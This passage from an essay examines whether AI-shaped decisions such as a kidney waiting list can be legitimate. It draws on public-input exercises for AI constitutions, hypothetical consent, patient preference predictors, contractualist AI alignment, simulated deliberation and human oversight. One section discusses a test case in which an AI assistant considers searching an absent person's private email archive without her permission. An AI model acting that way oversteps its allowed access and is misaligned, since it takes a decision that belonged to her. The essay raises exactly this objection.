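Steingrüber and Baum object to the claim that a democratic procedure could justify coercion, because some people might reasonably reject the procedure's own moral assumptions, for instance that votes should be equal. A vote also needs rules about who may vote, what the options are and how to count the votes. People can't settle all of these rules by voting, because that vote would need rules too.

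Kolodny and Viehoff have a partial answer, because on their view equality is the reason for holding the vote, so voters do not need to approve it. Someone who thinks aristocrats should have ten votes each rejects the idea that people are equals, and the procedure's authority does not depend on that person's agreement. But equality does not settle whether future patients should have a say in transplant rules, or whether a bare majority is enough. Democracies usually take such rules from constitutions that earlier generations wrote and later ones can amend. The power to amend them partly answers people who object to the rules they inherited.

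Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone, and suggest dividing the work between them. Someone has to identify the relevant considerations, judge how strong each one is, and combine them into a verdict. For example, the public could name the facts that should matter in deciding who gets a kidney, and experts could add any it had missed.

### What companies have done with public input

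AI companies have tried asking the public what values their models should have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which recruited 1,002 adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

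This comes closer to voting than the kidney survey does, because participants voted on general principles and knew that the results would shape an AI system. But the researchers made many choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. They also removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. The removed statements included one that would have had the AI report illegal activity, which the researchers excluded because the model had no way to do so.

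To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used a measure that protects minorities. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. Suppose one group contains four fifths of the participants, and 95% of that group and 40% of the other agree with a statement. Overall support is 84%, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72 to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which was 95. Anthropic (2023) gives the final number of principles as 75.

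A measure like this is good for finding common ground, but it tends to exclude the questions for which people most need a fair way to decide. The two groups disagreed, for example, about whether an AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first. Statements that divide the groups score badly and tend to be dropped, so whoever trains the model decides those questions. A hospital that used this method might produce a constitution that says the list should be fair and save lives but doesn't mention drinking.

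Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested and did about as well at mathematics and language. On a test of how well the models reflected American political opinion, it scored two to three percentage points lower for every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

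Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) calls the exercise an experiment and reports that about half the values in the public's constitution overlapped with those in the company's own. In March 2024 the company said it had drawn on the exercise to add a principle to Claude's constitution about accessibility for people with disabilities. The company kept the power to decide what to adopt, and its staff continued to write the constitution. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) speaks as an Anthropic employee who helped write Claude's current constitution.

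OpenAI ran an international exercise of about the same size on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to requests that the company had chosen. Another AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

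Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It lists "legitimacy concerns" among the limitations, because people may find it hard to follow a process with so many automated parts.

Making the process easier to follow would not give participants power over the result. In both exercises, the company chose the participants, set the question and decided what to do with the answers, which it could have ignored. The exercises were therefore consultations, which can still improve a policy and reveal objections. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises people who want democratic tools to give AI legitimacy without real accountability, and cites an earlier OpenAI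 call for pilot schemes as an example. The transplant committee would face the same criticism if it held a public meeting about the list and then approved the list unchanged.

### The case against "democratizing AI"

Himmelreich argues against solving this problem by giving the public more say over more decisions about AI. Himmelreich denies that AI needs new legitimation and warns that broad participation would overlap with existing institutions. It would also use a lot of resources, which Himmelreich argues leads to injustice. A patient who spends three days a week on dialysis has less time for public meetings than a healthy person with strong views about drinkers. Himmelreich also argues that participation is morally short-sighted, creating oversights and moral problems of its own, and that it is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it.

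The last point is persuasive for some injustices. If a hospital's records underestimate how ill poor patients are, it should correct the records, and it doesn't need a vote to do so. But the patient who asks what right the committee had to choose the rule has a different complaint, which correcting every error in the data would not answer.

Himmelreich would instead make existing administrative bodies more democratic. For kidney allocation, this might mean a transplant authority that answers to parliament, publishes its priorities and has patients on its board. Schuster and Kilov also worry that mass participation would be slow, expensive and a heavy burden on citizens.

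Others think this puts too much trust in existing institutions. Noorman and Swierstra (2023), in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, argue that proposals for outside democratic control underestimate how far AI influences democracy itself. For example, Engel says AI makes it easier for citizens whom no party represents to organise, but also helps candidates send each voter a different message and hide policies that voter would dislike. If voters do not know what a party intends to do about transplants, electing it does little to authorise its transplant policy.

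In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means, which accounts for some of the dispute. Himmelreich opposes wider participation in decisions about AI, from development to deployment, but not democratic control of the public bodies that use it.

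### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human intelligence. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. Their reasoning resembles the view that better decisions earn authority. They think that refusing would be irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. Alexandr Wang of Meta opposed any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

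Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions, even if the decisions were worse as a result.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also said that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

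In his reply, Amodei distinguished governing from carrying out tasks. Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable for AI to drive a car or design a cancer drug with little human involvement. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei, as Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

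The distinction between performing a task and governing is useful, but the kidney list shows that one system can do both. The company's model sorts patients by priority and also decides what the priorities are, which is governing. Ranking patients would be only a task if someone with the authority to set the priorities had already done so.

Voters might also choose to hand power to AI. The principle of equal influence would support this if they could take the power back, as they can with a government. If they gave it up permanently, they would have equal influence on the day of the vote but none afterwards, and people born later would never have any.

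Keeping humans in charge is not enough, because those humans may be a small group that nobody chose. Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and that a few executives and officials are settling such questions in private. By the standard of equal influence, Altman's control over these decisions needs authorisation as much as an AI system's would.

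Legislatures in some countries may not be free to give this authorisation. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that American attempts to regulate the content of AI constitutions run into the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A law on how hospitals may use an AI's ranking would probably be easier to defend than one on what a company may write in its model's constitution.

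Some people would create new institutions instead. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in July 2026, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such assemblies usually choose members by lot, which can give everyone the same chance of a seat, and members have more time to deliberate than survey respondents do. But people without a seat could not vote the members out, and an assembly independent of governments would still need them to enforce its decisions.

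## Whether predicted agreement can stand in for actual agreement

An assembly of patients would take months to organise, and some people on the kidney list would die before it finished. The company could instead simulate each of the 200 patients from records and interviews, have the simulations debate the hospital's two remaining rules overnight, and report which rule they settled on. The hospital could then tell the patient near the bottom of the list that she would have agreed to that rule.

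She could reply that she didn't.

### Agreements nobody made

Rawls defended his principles of justice by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own talents, tastes or place in society. Ronald Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, objected that such a choice cannot bind anybody, because nobody made it. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract.

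In one of Ronald Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because she is about to win. She would certainly have agreed to this rule if someone had proposed it before the game, but that only shows that the rule is fair, which the first player could have argued directly. In another example, the owner of a painting would sell it for $100 on Monday because she does not know its value. On Tuesday she learns that it is valuable. Nobody thinks that her willingness to sell on Monday would entitle a court to make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

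If the patient would have agreed to the hospital's rule because it is fair, the hospital can explain why it is fair without mentioning the simulation. If she would have agreed only because she did not yet know how the rule would affect her, she is in the same position as the owner of the painting.

Dworkin allowed an exception. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may consider that the man would consent to a transfusion. The man already leans towards that decision when the doctor makes it, so he loses nothing by not being asked.

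Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, builds on cases like this one. He first answers the worry from the poker game, that a person's reasons for agreeing are what justify the act and the agreement adds nothing. An unconscious patient might want a transfusion because she fears death, loves her family or hopes to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor does not need to know which. The transfusion may be permissible because she would say yes, whatever her reason.

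Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a blood transfusion, one because her Christian Science faith forbids it and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the man who fears needles, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling. Her faith is central to who she is, whereas he may regard his fear as something to overcome. On this view, what people would have agreed to matters when it expresses their deep commitments.

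Enoch concludes that actual consent protects both nonalienation and sovereignty. Nonalienation roughly means that what happens to people fits their deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the final say over what is theirs to decide. Hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation but not with sovereignty. For example, if someone refuses sex, having sex with them is impermissible even if they would have agreed in other circumstances.

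### Predicting what one patient would choose

A man with kidney failure has a stroke and can no longer make decisions, and his doctors have to decide whether to continue dialysis. In many countries they would ask his family to make a substituted judgement, which means choosing what he would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a normative claim that the right decision is the one the patient would have made.

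The normative claim is a bridge premise, and it is much more plausible than the one the kidney company needs. The decision is mainly about the man's own life, and someone else has to make it because he can't. Medical evidence often can't settle it either, because the answer depends on how he would weigh a longer life against a better one. In these circumstances, an accurate description of his values is a strong reason to choose the option that fits them.

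A systematic review found that families mispredicted the patient's choice in about a third of cases. Most people leave no written instructions, and according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), the instructions that exist often don't cover the situation that arises.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes a statistical aid that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various imaginary situations. A model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. Doctors could then enter the stroke patient's characteristics and get the probability that he would want dialysis to continue.

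Critics objected that this does not respect his autonomy, because decisions about him should reflect his own values, not correlations in the population (*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, 2026). If 80% of married Catholics his age would want dialysis, a prediction that he would too might well be right, but it would not be based on anything he thought or said.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version that would use information about the individual. Developers would further train a large language model on a person's emails, health records, interviews or questionnaires, so that it answered as that person would. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since built a similar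 prototype using somewhat different methods. The prototype was right up to 70.6% of the time, which is about as accurate as families are typically estimated to be, or more accurate.

Nobody can check such a prediction against what the stroke patient would have wanted. Researchers instead describe a situation to people who can still make their own decisions, ask what they would want, and compare their answers with the model's predictions. Earp and colleagues accept that this leaves some doubt. Even a patient who recovers and gives an opinion may have been changed by the illness. But the same doubt applies to the family's judgement, and Earp and colleagues think it is fairer to compare the model with the family than to require certainty.

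Other critics worry that a model trained on people's social media posts might learn the edited version of themselves that they present there. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can use other sources, and that people also say what sounds good when they discuss future care with their relatives. The model may also fall back on whatever view was most common in its original training data, which would bring back the problem with the statistical version.

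A model trained on the messages of Enoch's patient who fears needles might correctly predict that he would refuse a transfusion. On Enoch's view, that prediction should carry little weight, because the refusal does not express the patient's commitments. A developer who only tries to make predictions more accurate could therefore build a model that predicts choices based on fear as accurately as those based on conviction.

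It would help if the model gave reasons for its predictions. In an example that Earp and colleagues quote, the model cites an email John wrote about a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. His family can find the email and consider whether he meant it or was only upset that day.

Earp and colleagues also welcome Ballantyne and Style's suggestion to use the model while people can still decide for themselves. The model would draft instructions for their future care, which they would then correct and approve. This seems the best use of the technology, because the person makes the final decision and the model only saves effort.

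None of this applies to the kidney list. What the stroke patient would have wanted is a reason to treat him a certain way, but what patient B would have wanted is not a reason to take away patient A's place.

### Modelling what a group would agree to

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, which the psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, extends prediction to groups. It starts from the theory that people approach moral questions by trying to do what everyone affected would agree to. On this theory, people rarely have time to work that out, so they use shortcuts and save the harder thinking for cases that need it. Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems should do the same.

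The ideal is a negotiation between everyone affected about the case in front of them. An AI system can save effort by simulating the negotiation, or by reusing the result of an earlier one. It can also save effort by applying an agreement that covers many cases. Combining these gives nine methods:

| | About one case | About how much each person's welfare counts | About a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
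| **Real people negotiate** | Those affected meet and settle it | A public health body negotiates the weights | A legislature passes a law |
| **AI simulates a negotiation** | Virtual bargaining: model each person's interests and work out what they would accept | Work out how much a person would think an act shows their welfare counts | Universalization: imagine everyone following the rule and ask whether the result is acceptable |
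| **AI reuses earlier results** | Follow a precedent | Apply weights already agreed | Apply a rule already agreed |

The methods towards the bottom right generally need the fewest resources and are the least accurate. Levine and colleagues think real negotiation matters most in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. The choice between the hospital's two rules is such a situation, so by their own theory the hospital has a reason to ask the patients.

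To say what counts as a good agreement, they suggest a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each person, take the gain from an arrangement compared with what that person would have without any agreement, then multiply the gains together:

mutual benefit = (gain of person 1) × (gain of person 2) × … × (gain of person N)

Suppose a hospital must choose between two dialysis timetables for two patients. The first gives each patient a gain of 4, and the second gives one patient a gain of 9 and the other a gain of 1. The second has the larger sum (10 against 8), but the first has the larger product (16 against 9), because multiplying favours arrangements that leave nobody with very little.

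Now suppose that the first patient can afford a private clinic, which would be worth 3 to her. What she gains from agreeing with the hospital falls by 3 under either timetable:

| | Gains without the clinic | Product | Gains with the clinic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First timetable | 4 and 4 | 16 | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| Second timetable | 9 and 1 | 9 | 6 and 1 | 6 |

The second timetable now wins. The patient with money gets the hours she likes because she needs the hospital less, although neither patient's health has changed.

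A formula that ignored people's alternatives might recommend agreements they would reject, because people have no reason to join an agreement that leaves them worse off than their best alternative. That is a case for letting bargaining strength count in this way, but it doesn't explain the result here. The first timetable would still leave the richer patient better off than the clinic would, so she has no reason to reject it. The formula favours her only because her alternative is good, and the people with the worst alternatives are usually the poorest.

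Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, but having a private clinic nearby is none of these. Rawls avoided the problem by having people choose without knowing what advantages they had. The hospital could similarly leave the clinic out of the calculation, and then the first timetable would win again. But it would have to argue that wealth should not affect dialysis hours, a moral claim that no study of how people bargain could establish.

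The formula also needs adapting when only one person can gain. If A gets the kidney, B gains nothing, and if B gets it, A gains nothing, so the product is zero either way. The hospital could compare chances of getting the kidney instead. Suppose again that A would gain 18 years and B 8. If A's chance is p, the product of their expected gains is

18p × 8(1 − p) = 144p(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 0.5. The formula therefore recommends a fair coin, however much more A would gain, whereas Scanlon's test put A first with the same figures. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that someone could replace mutual benefit with Scanlon's standard, or with total benefit. The choice between them can decide who gets the kidney.

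An AI system also has to decide how much effort to spend. Levine and colleagues say it should pick the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the effort the method takes. If a familiar rule would lead to the timetable worth 9 with effort valued at 1, and a simulated negotiation would find the one worth 16 with effort valued at 3, the simulation is better, by 13 to 8. If the simulation took effort valued at 9, the rule would be better, by 8 to 7. The subtraction only makes sense once someone has decided how much computing a given benefit to a patient is worth.

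### The premise added to the psychology

Even if people do approximate what everyone would agree to, it doesn't follow that they should. Levine and colleagues bridge this is-ought gap by taking contractualism as their moral ideal. Like Gabriel and Keeling, they defend it by arguing that a fair agreement prevents one party from imposing its values on the rest. This is a good philosophical argument, but it supports reaching a fair agreement more directly than predicting one.

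The researchers developed their instructions on 130 short cases and tested them on 240 cases involving AI agents, half easy and half hard. In each case, someone could gain by breaking a rule that protected a person nobody could contact. In an easy practice case, a stranger offers Hank ten cents to pour concrete down his absent neighbour's drains. In a hard practice case, the stranger offers $1 million to replace a flower in the neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. The researchers set the correct answers by mutual benefit, so the correct answer was to keep the rule in every easy case and break it in every hard one.

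Four language models from 2025 answered each case under four sets of instructions: give a yes or no, apply the obvious rules, simulate a negotiation, or first decide whether the case was unusual and important enough to need a simulation. Nearly every answer to the easy cases was correct. On the hard cases, the models did badly when they applied rules and almost perfectly when they simulated a negotiation, though the simulations needed the most text. When the models chose the method, both accuracy and length were in between.

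These results show that models can apply the theory and save effort where a rule is enough, but not that the people in the stories would agree, since the researchers supplied the answers. The researchers also had to write the normative premise into the instructions for simulating a negotiation. They told the models to treat whatever the bargainers decided as the moral answer and to "ignore all prior assumptions about rights, virtue, and so on".

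Dworkin's objection also applies to the plastic flower. The neighbour would presumably accept it in exchange for part of the million dollars. But in the story Hank may spend the money as he likes, so he doesn't have to share it. The imagined agreement gives Hank permission, but the neighbour doesn't get the payment that would have been the reason to agree.

In another case, the absent person does benefit. An AI assistant considers searching the private email archive of Chloe, who is away, for one message that would rescue her team's project. Success would bring the team $1.2 million in bonuses and give Chloe two years of job security. She would very probably agree if asked. Enoch's distinction explains why she might still object to learning of the search only afterwards, because the decision to open the archive was hers.

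Levine and colleagues also describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. Every neighbour has agreed to one late New Year's Eve party, and an AI system with this information could advise the police to allow it. That advice seems right, but in this case the neighbours have actually agreed, and the system only has to detect their agreement.

### Simulating a deliberating public

The hospital could learn from a simulation what its 200 patients would agree to only if the simulated patients started with the views real patients hold and changed them as real patients would. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements in South Korea with six language models.

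In the first test, AI models answered eight questions from national surveys as 640 fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. The answers from the main model, GPT-6-sol, missed the real figures for each demographic group by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons, the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another. The simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of these and in the opposite direction in 51, which is about as accurate as random guessing.

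Next, groups of six simulated citizens debated for three rounds, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. The researchers then repeated the debates with each participant able to see only its own earlier contributions. With five of the six models, the groups ended up, on average, nearly where they had in the first debates, which suggests that much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on what other participants said.

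Jang and colleagues also compared the models with a real panel of South Korean citizens that considered in 2017 whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers created 498 simulated participants from real survey records of age, sex, province, occupation and political party. In the real panel, 57.0% of those who took a side wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue, and 59.2% after three days of discussion. In the simulated panels, initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%. After their debates, all six had a majority for stopping, so a government that relied on any of them would have got the opposite of the real panel's recommendation.

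The models could state the real panel's decision when the researchers asked directly, but this did not explain the mismatch. Using a fictional name for the plant brought no model more than two points closer to the real result. The simulated citizens were also less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when they gave no source. When the researchers presented the same argument as the simulated citizen's own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% changed sides.

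A reader of the transcripts might not notice any of this. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared human deliberation with 1,980 runs of five-member AI groups. The runs covered 11 combinations of models from late 2025 and 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. A third of the runs were controls, in which the groups answered the questions twice without discussion. On an automated measure of whether speakers justify their views, show respect and engage with each other, the AI groups averaged 2.94 out of 4 and a human comparison group scored 2.98.

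Flechtner's second measure assesses whether a group comes to understand its own disagreements. Members rate a list of considerations, such as cost or fairness, and rank some policies. For each pair of members, the measure compares the correlation between their ratings with the correlation between their rankings. If the ratings correlate at 0.8 and the rankings at 0.2, the gap is 0.6, and the pair scores 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. Two members who disagree about everything can still score 1, as long as they disagree as much about the policies as they do about the considerations.

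Discussion raised this score by about 0.10 in the human assemblies and by about 0.03 in the AI groups, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The groups improved most on a practical question about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle, but scores fell on contested questions such as Swiss healthcare reform. Whether past drinking should count against a kidney patient seems more like a contested question.

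The AI groups also started with less disagreement. The average distance between members' answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 in the human assemblies. People's answers moved closer together during discussion, while the models' answers moved slightly apart. In 60 further runs, Flechtner tried to increase the initial disagreement by giving each AI participant a viewpoint drawn from real assembly members. The starting distance rose to 27.7, more than in the human groups, but the measure of shared understanding did not improve.

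With only 12 topics, the differences between topics are suggestive at best. Flechtner also points out that the second measure cannot capture power or whether people feel recognised. A patient whose fears about dialysis have never been taken seriously might benefit from a meeting in ways that would not show up in a correlation.

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) tries to model changes of mind with an explicit rule. Its program picks out the arguments a person receives, scores their strength, and adds them up for and against. One setting controls how readily the person takes up new arguments, and another controls how firmly they hold their original view. Anyone can trace a change in the simulated opinion to the arguments that produced it, which is impossible with an ordinary transcript.

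The researchers applied the rule to 2,495 records of people in online discussions, scoring opinions from −1 to 1. Its predictions had a typical error of 0.466, only slightly better than the 0.489 from predicting that nobody would change their mind. More than half the people did not change their opinions, and 400 moved against the arguments they had received. The rule did much better for the 542 who moved in the direction of the arguments, but the researchers could identify this group only because they already knew everyone's final opinion. A hospital trying to predict the outcome of a meeting would not know which of its patients belonged to this group.

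### Habermas on real discourse

Better models may pass all these tests, but the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives a reason to think that predicted agreement would still not be enough. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a rational discussion, and he insists that people actually hold that discussion. A good enough simulation might predict whether everyone could accept the norm, but in his view no one can complete the discussion alone by imagining what the others would contribute, however impartial they try to be.

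One of Habermas's reasons for requiring actual agreement is that people often misunderstand what others need, and sometimes what they need themselves, until somebody contradicts them. A committee member might think waiting mostly means lost time, then learn from a patient that the worst part is never being able to leave the city. Another reason concerns who makes the law. Boston Review's *Between Facts and Norms*, a review of Habermas's book of that title, quotes his claim that the democratic procedure for making law is "the only postmetaphysical source of legitimacy". Roughly, once people no longer share a religion or a picture of the world that could justify the law, it can have authority over them only if they take part in making it. The review adds that he criticised Rawls for seeking support in the hypothetical deliberations of imaginary people.

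One objection is that confident speakers dominate real discussions, and some present and future patients never take part. Somebody has to consider what those absent people would say, and a simulation might sometimes do that better than the chairman. Habermas can accept this help as long as real people discuss what the simulation suggests and can reject it.

The Habermas Machine, an AI system developed by other researchers, relies partly on predicted agreement. It drafts a statement that a group might agree on, then revises the draft after the members rate it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Flechtner objects that people can approve of a well-worded statement without having considered one another's reasons. Participants can still reject the statement, though, which the 200 patients in the company's overnight simulation could not do.

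### What a good simulation could justify

How much evidence the hospital needs depends on what it wants to do with the simulation. It could use it to prepare for a real meeting, by listing objections that the committee has overlooked. Patients would have to recognise the arguments as ones they might make, and the list would have to include most of the objections that people raise in real meetings, but the simulated patients would not need to represent the real ones accurately. Jang and colleagues think this use is promising, though their study compared only opinions, not arguments.

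Forecasting what patients would decide requires much more. The hospital could hold several real panels on transplant rules, keep the results from the company, and ask it to predict them. The simulation would need to match the panels' final decisions and the starting views of particular groups, such as people on dialysis and former heavy drinkers. It should also do better than assuming that nobody changes their mind, and better than the same simulated patients talking to themselves. The panels would have to include contested questions like the drinking penalty, since the hospital would learn little from a simulation that succeeded only on easy ones.

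A simulation that passed could reasonably help the hospital choose which of ten draft rules to put to a real panel. It might also support a temporary rule if the old one had failed and patients would die while the panel met. The hospital would then be a little like Dworkin's doctor, who acts on a guess because he can't ask his patient yet. But unlike the bleeding man, some patients would miss out on a kidney because of the guess, so the hospital would need to show that the rule was fair to them and replace it once the panel had decided.

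Even a simulation that is never wrong gives the patients no influence over the rule. It may correctly predict how each of the 200 patients would vote, with 118 for the waiting-time rule and 82 for the other, but the company still chooses the question, builds the participants and decides when the discussion is over. Similarly, a pollster with a perfect record cannot put the winner of an election into office, because the voters have not yet voted. The 82 could have accepted losing a vote in which they had the same say as everyone else, but here they never had the chance to persuade the others or to change their own minds before the count.

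## Whether anyone can answer for a decision that AI has shaped

Suppose the hospital does what its critics ask. A transplant authority that answers to parliament consults real patients and adopts the waiting-time rule, and the company rewrites its software to apply it. A year later, the patient near the bottom of the list finds that her records give the wrong date for her first dialysis session. The vote on the rule can't correct that error, so she needs somebody who has to listen to her and can move her up if she is right.

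### The parts of accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in 2007. In his definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an ombudsman. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People subject to a decision also need contestation, which means they can start the process themselves and have a real prospect of changing the result.

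The hospital's original arrangement lacked most of this. The committee signed the list but had not chosen the weights, and the company that chose them never dealt with patients. A complaints office could read the patient's letter but could not change her rank. If she should have had a kidney in March, someone else would now have it, and neither the committee nor the company would lose anything.

Accountability matters for legitimacy because unelected people make so many decisions about others. Few of us voted for a judge or a benefits officer, and we seldom agree to their rulings. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that someone dominates me if they can interfere in my life as they please, even if they never do. If I can challenge an official's decision in an independent court, she can't act just as she pleases. The patient who can force a new hearing likewise has some power over the people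 who rank her, unlike a servant who depends on his master's kindness.

Accountability doesn't seem to be enough by itself. The rival company in the earlier example, which breaks into the hospital's computers and replaces the list, might publish its reasons, set up an appeals panel and compensate patients for mistakes. That would make its power less arbitrary, but the company would still be an intruder, because somebody has to have granted that power and nobody did.

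### Oversight and reasons together

Schuster and Kilov ask for both indirect democratic oversight and reasonable justifications. We can have good reason to accept a decision we disagree with if it came from a democratic procedure or from someone who probably knows better. The public health officials in their example can't fully offer either reason, since nobody votes on their decisions and they aren't moral experts. Schuster and Kilov think that oversight and justification are each too weak alone to make up for this, but are plausibly enough together.

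Explanations and oversight are each a weak reason to accept an AI-assisted decision as legitimate, but together they seem to be a strong one because each is of little use without the other. Overseers who aren't given the reasons for a decision have nothing to assess, and a patient who is given them but has no overseer to turn to can only argue with the hospital.

Schuster and Kilov expect AI to require new institutions to balance the power of systems that make decisions at great scale, and new technology to make a system's explanations match how it reached its decisions. They also see an opportunity for people to dispute results directly with the system, which could be faster than going through a government office. The patient might correct her dialysis date in a few minutes. If the system didn't accept the correction, though, she would need to appeal to someone else, because a system is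 a poor forum for appeals against its own rankings.

They describe the proposal as programmatic and leave designing the institutions to others. The hospital already has an obvious candidate for the first line of oversight, a committee that reads the list and signs it.

### Whether a human signature helps

The committee approved 52 lists and made two changes. This record is equally consistent with the lists being nearly perfect and with the committee barely checking them.

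In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied how far people go along with AI in moral dilemmas. They divided 165 people in Russia between a control group and three experimental groups of about 41 each. Everyone faced 18 dilemmas like the trolley problem. In 12 of them, the experimental groups heard answers that most people would reject. One group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. Another heard the answers from a synthetic voice that they took for an AI system, and the third heard the same kind of voice add a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

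A lower score on the study's index means more conformity. The average was 1.12 for the group with human actors, 1.23 for the group that heard AI reasoning, and 1.56 for the group that heard bare AI answers. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many people were agreeing aloud without being persuaded. In the group that heard AI reasoning, only 2.6% differed, which suggests that the reasoning changed what people thought.

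The experiment used no real AI system, and no real patient had anything at stake. The actors gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show that people find an argument more persuasive when it comes from a machine. Changing your mind when you hear an argument isn't a fault, either. But the researchers had chosen these answers because they went against common moral judgement, and a sentence of philosophy made them more acceptable. A committee that asks for each ranking to be explained may become less likely to notice a bad ranking. One participant said the AI had given "something of a hint" and still felt that they alone had made the decision.

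Experiments with professionals give more direct evidence about errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. A deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy from 73% to about 62%, and pictures showing what the model had relied on did not significantly help.

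Reviewers who do intervene can also make things worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 places on the kidney list are wrong by the authority's own rule. A diligent committee corrects 20 of them but also moves 30 patients whose places were right, so the list now has 60 errors. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's advice on releasing defendants before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

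People do better when they have information that the system lacks. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

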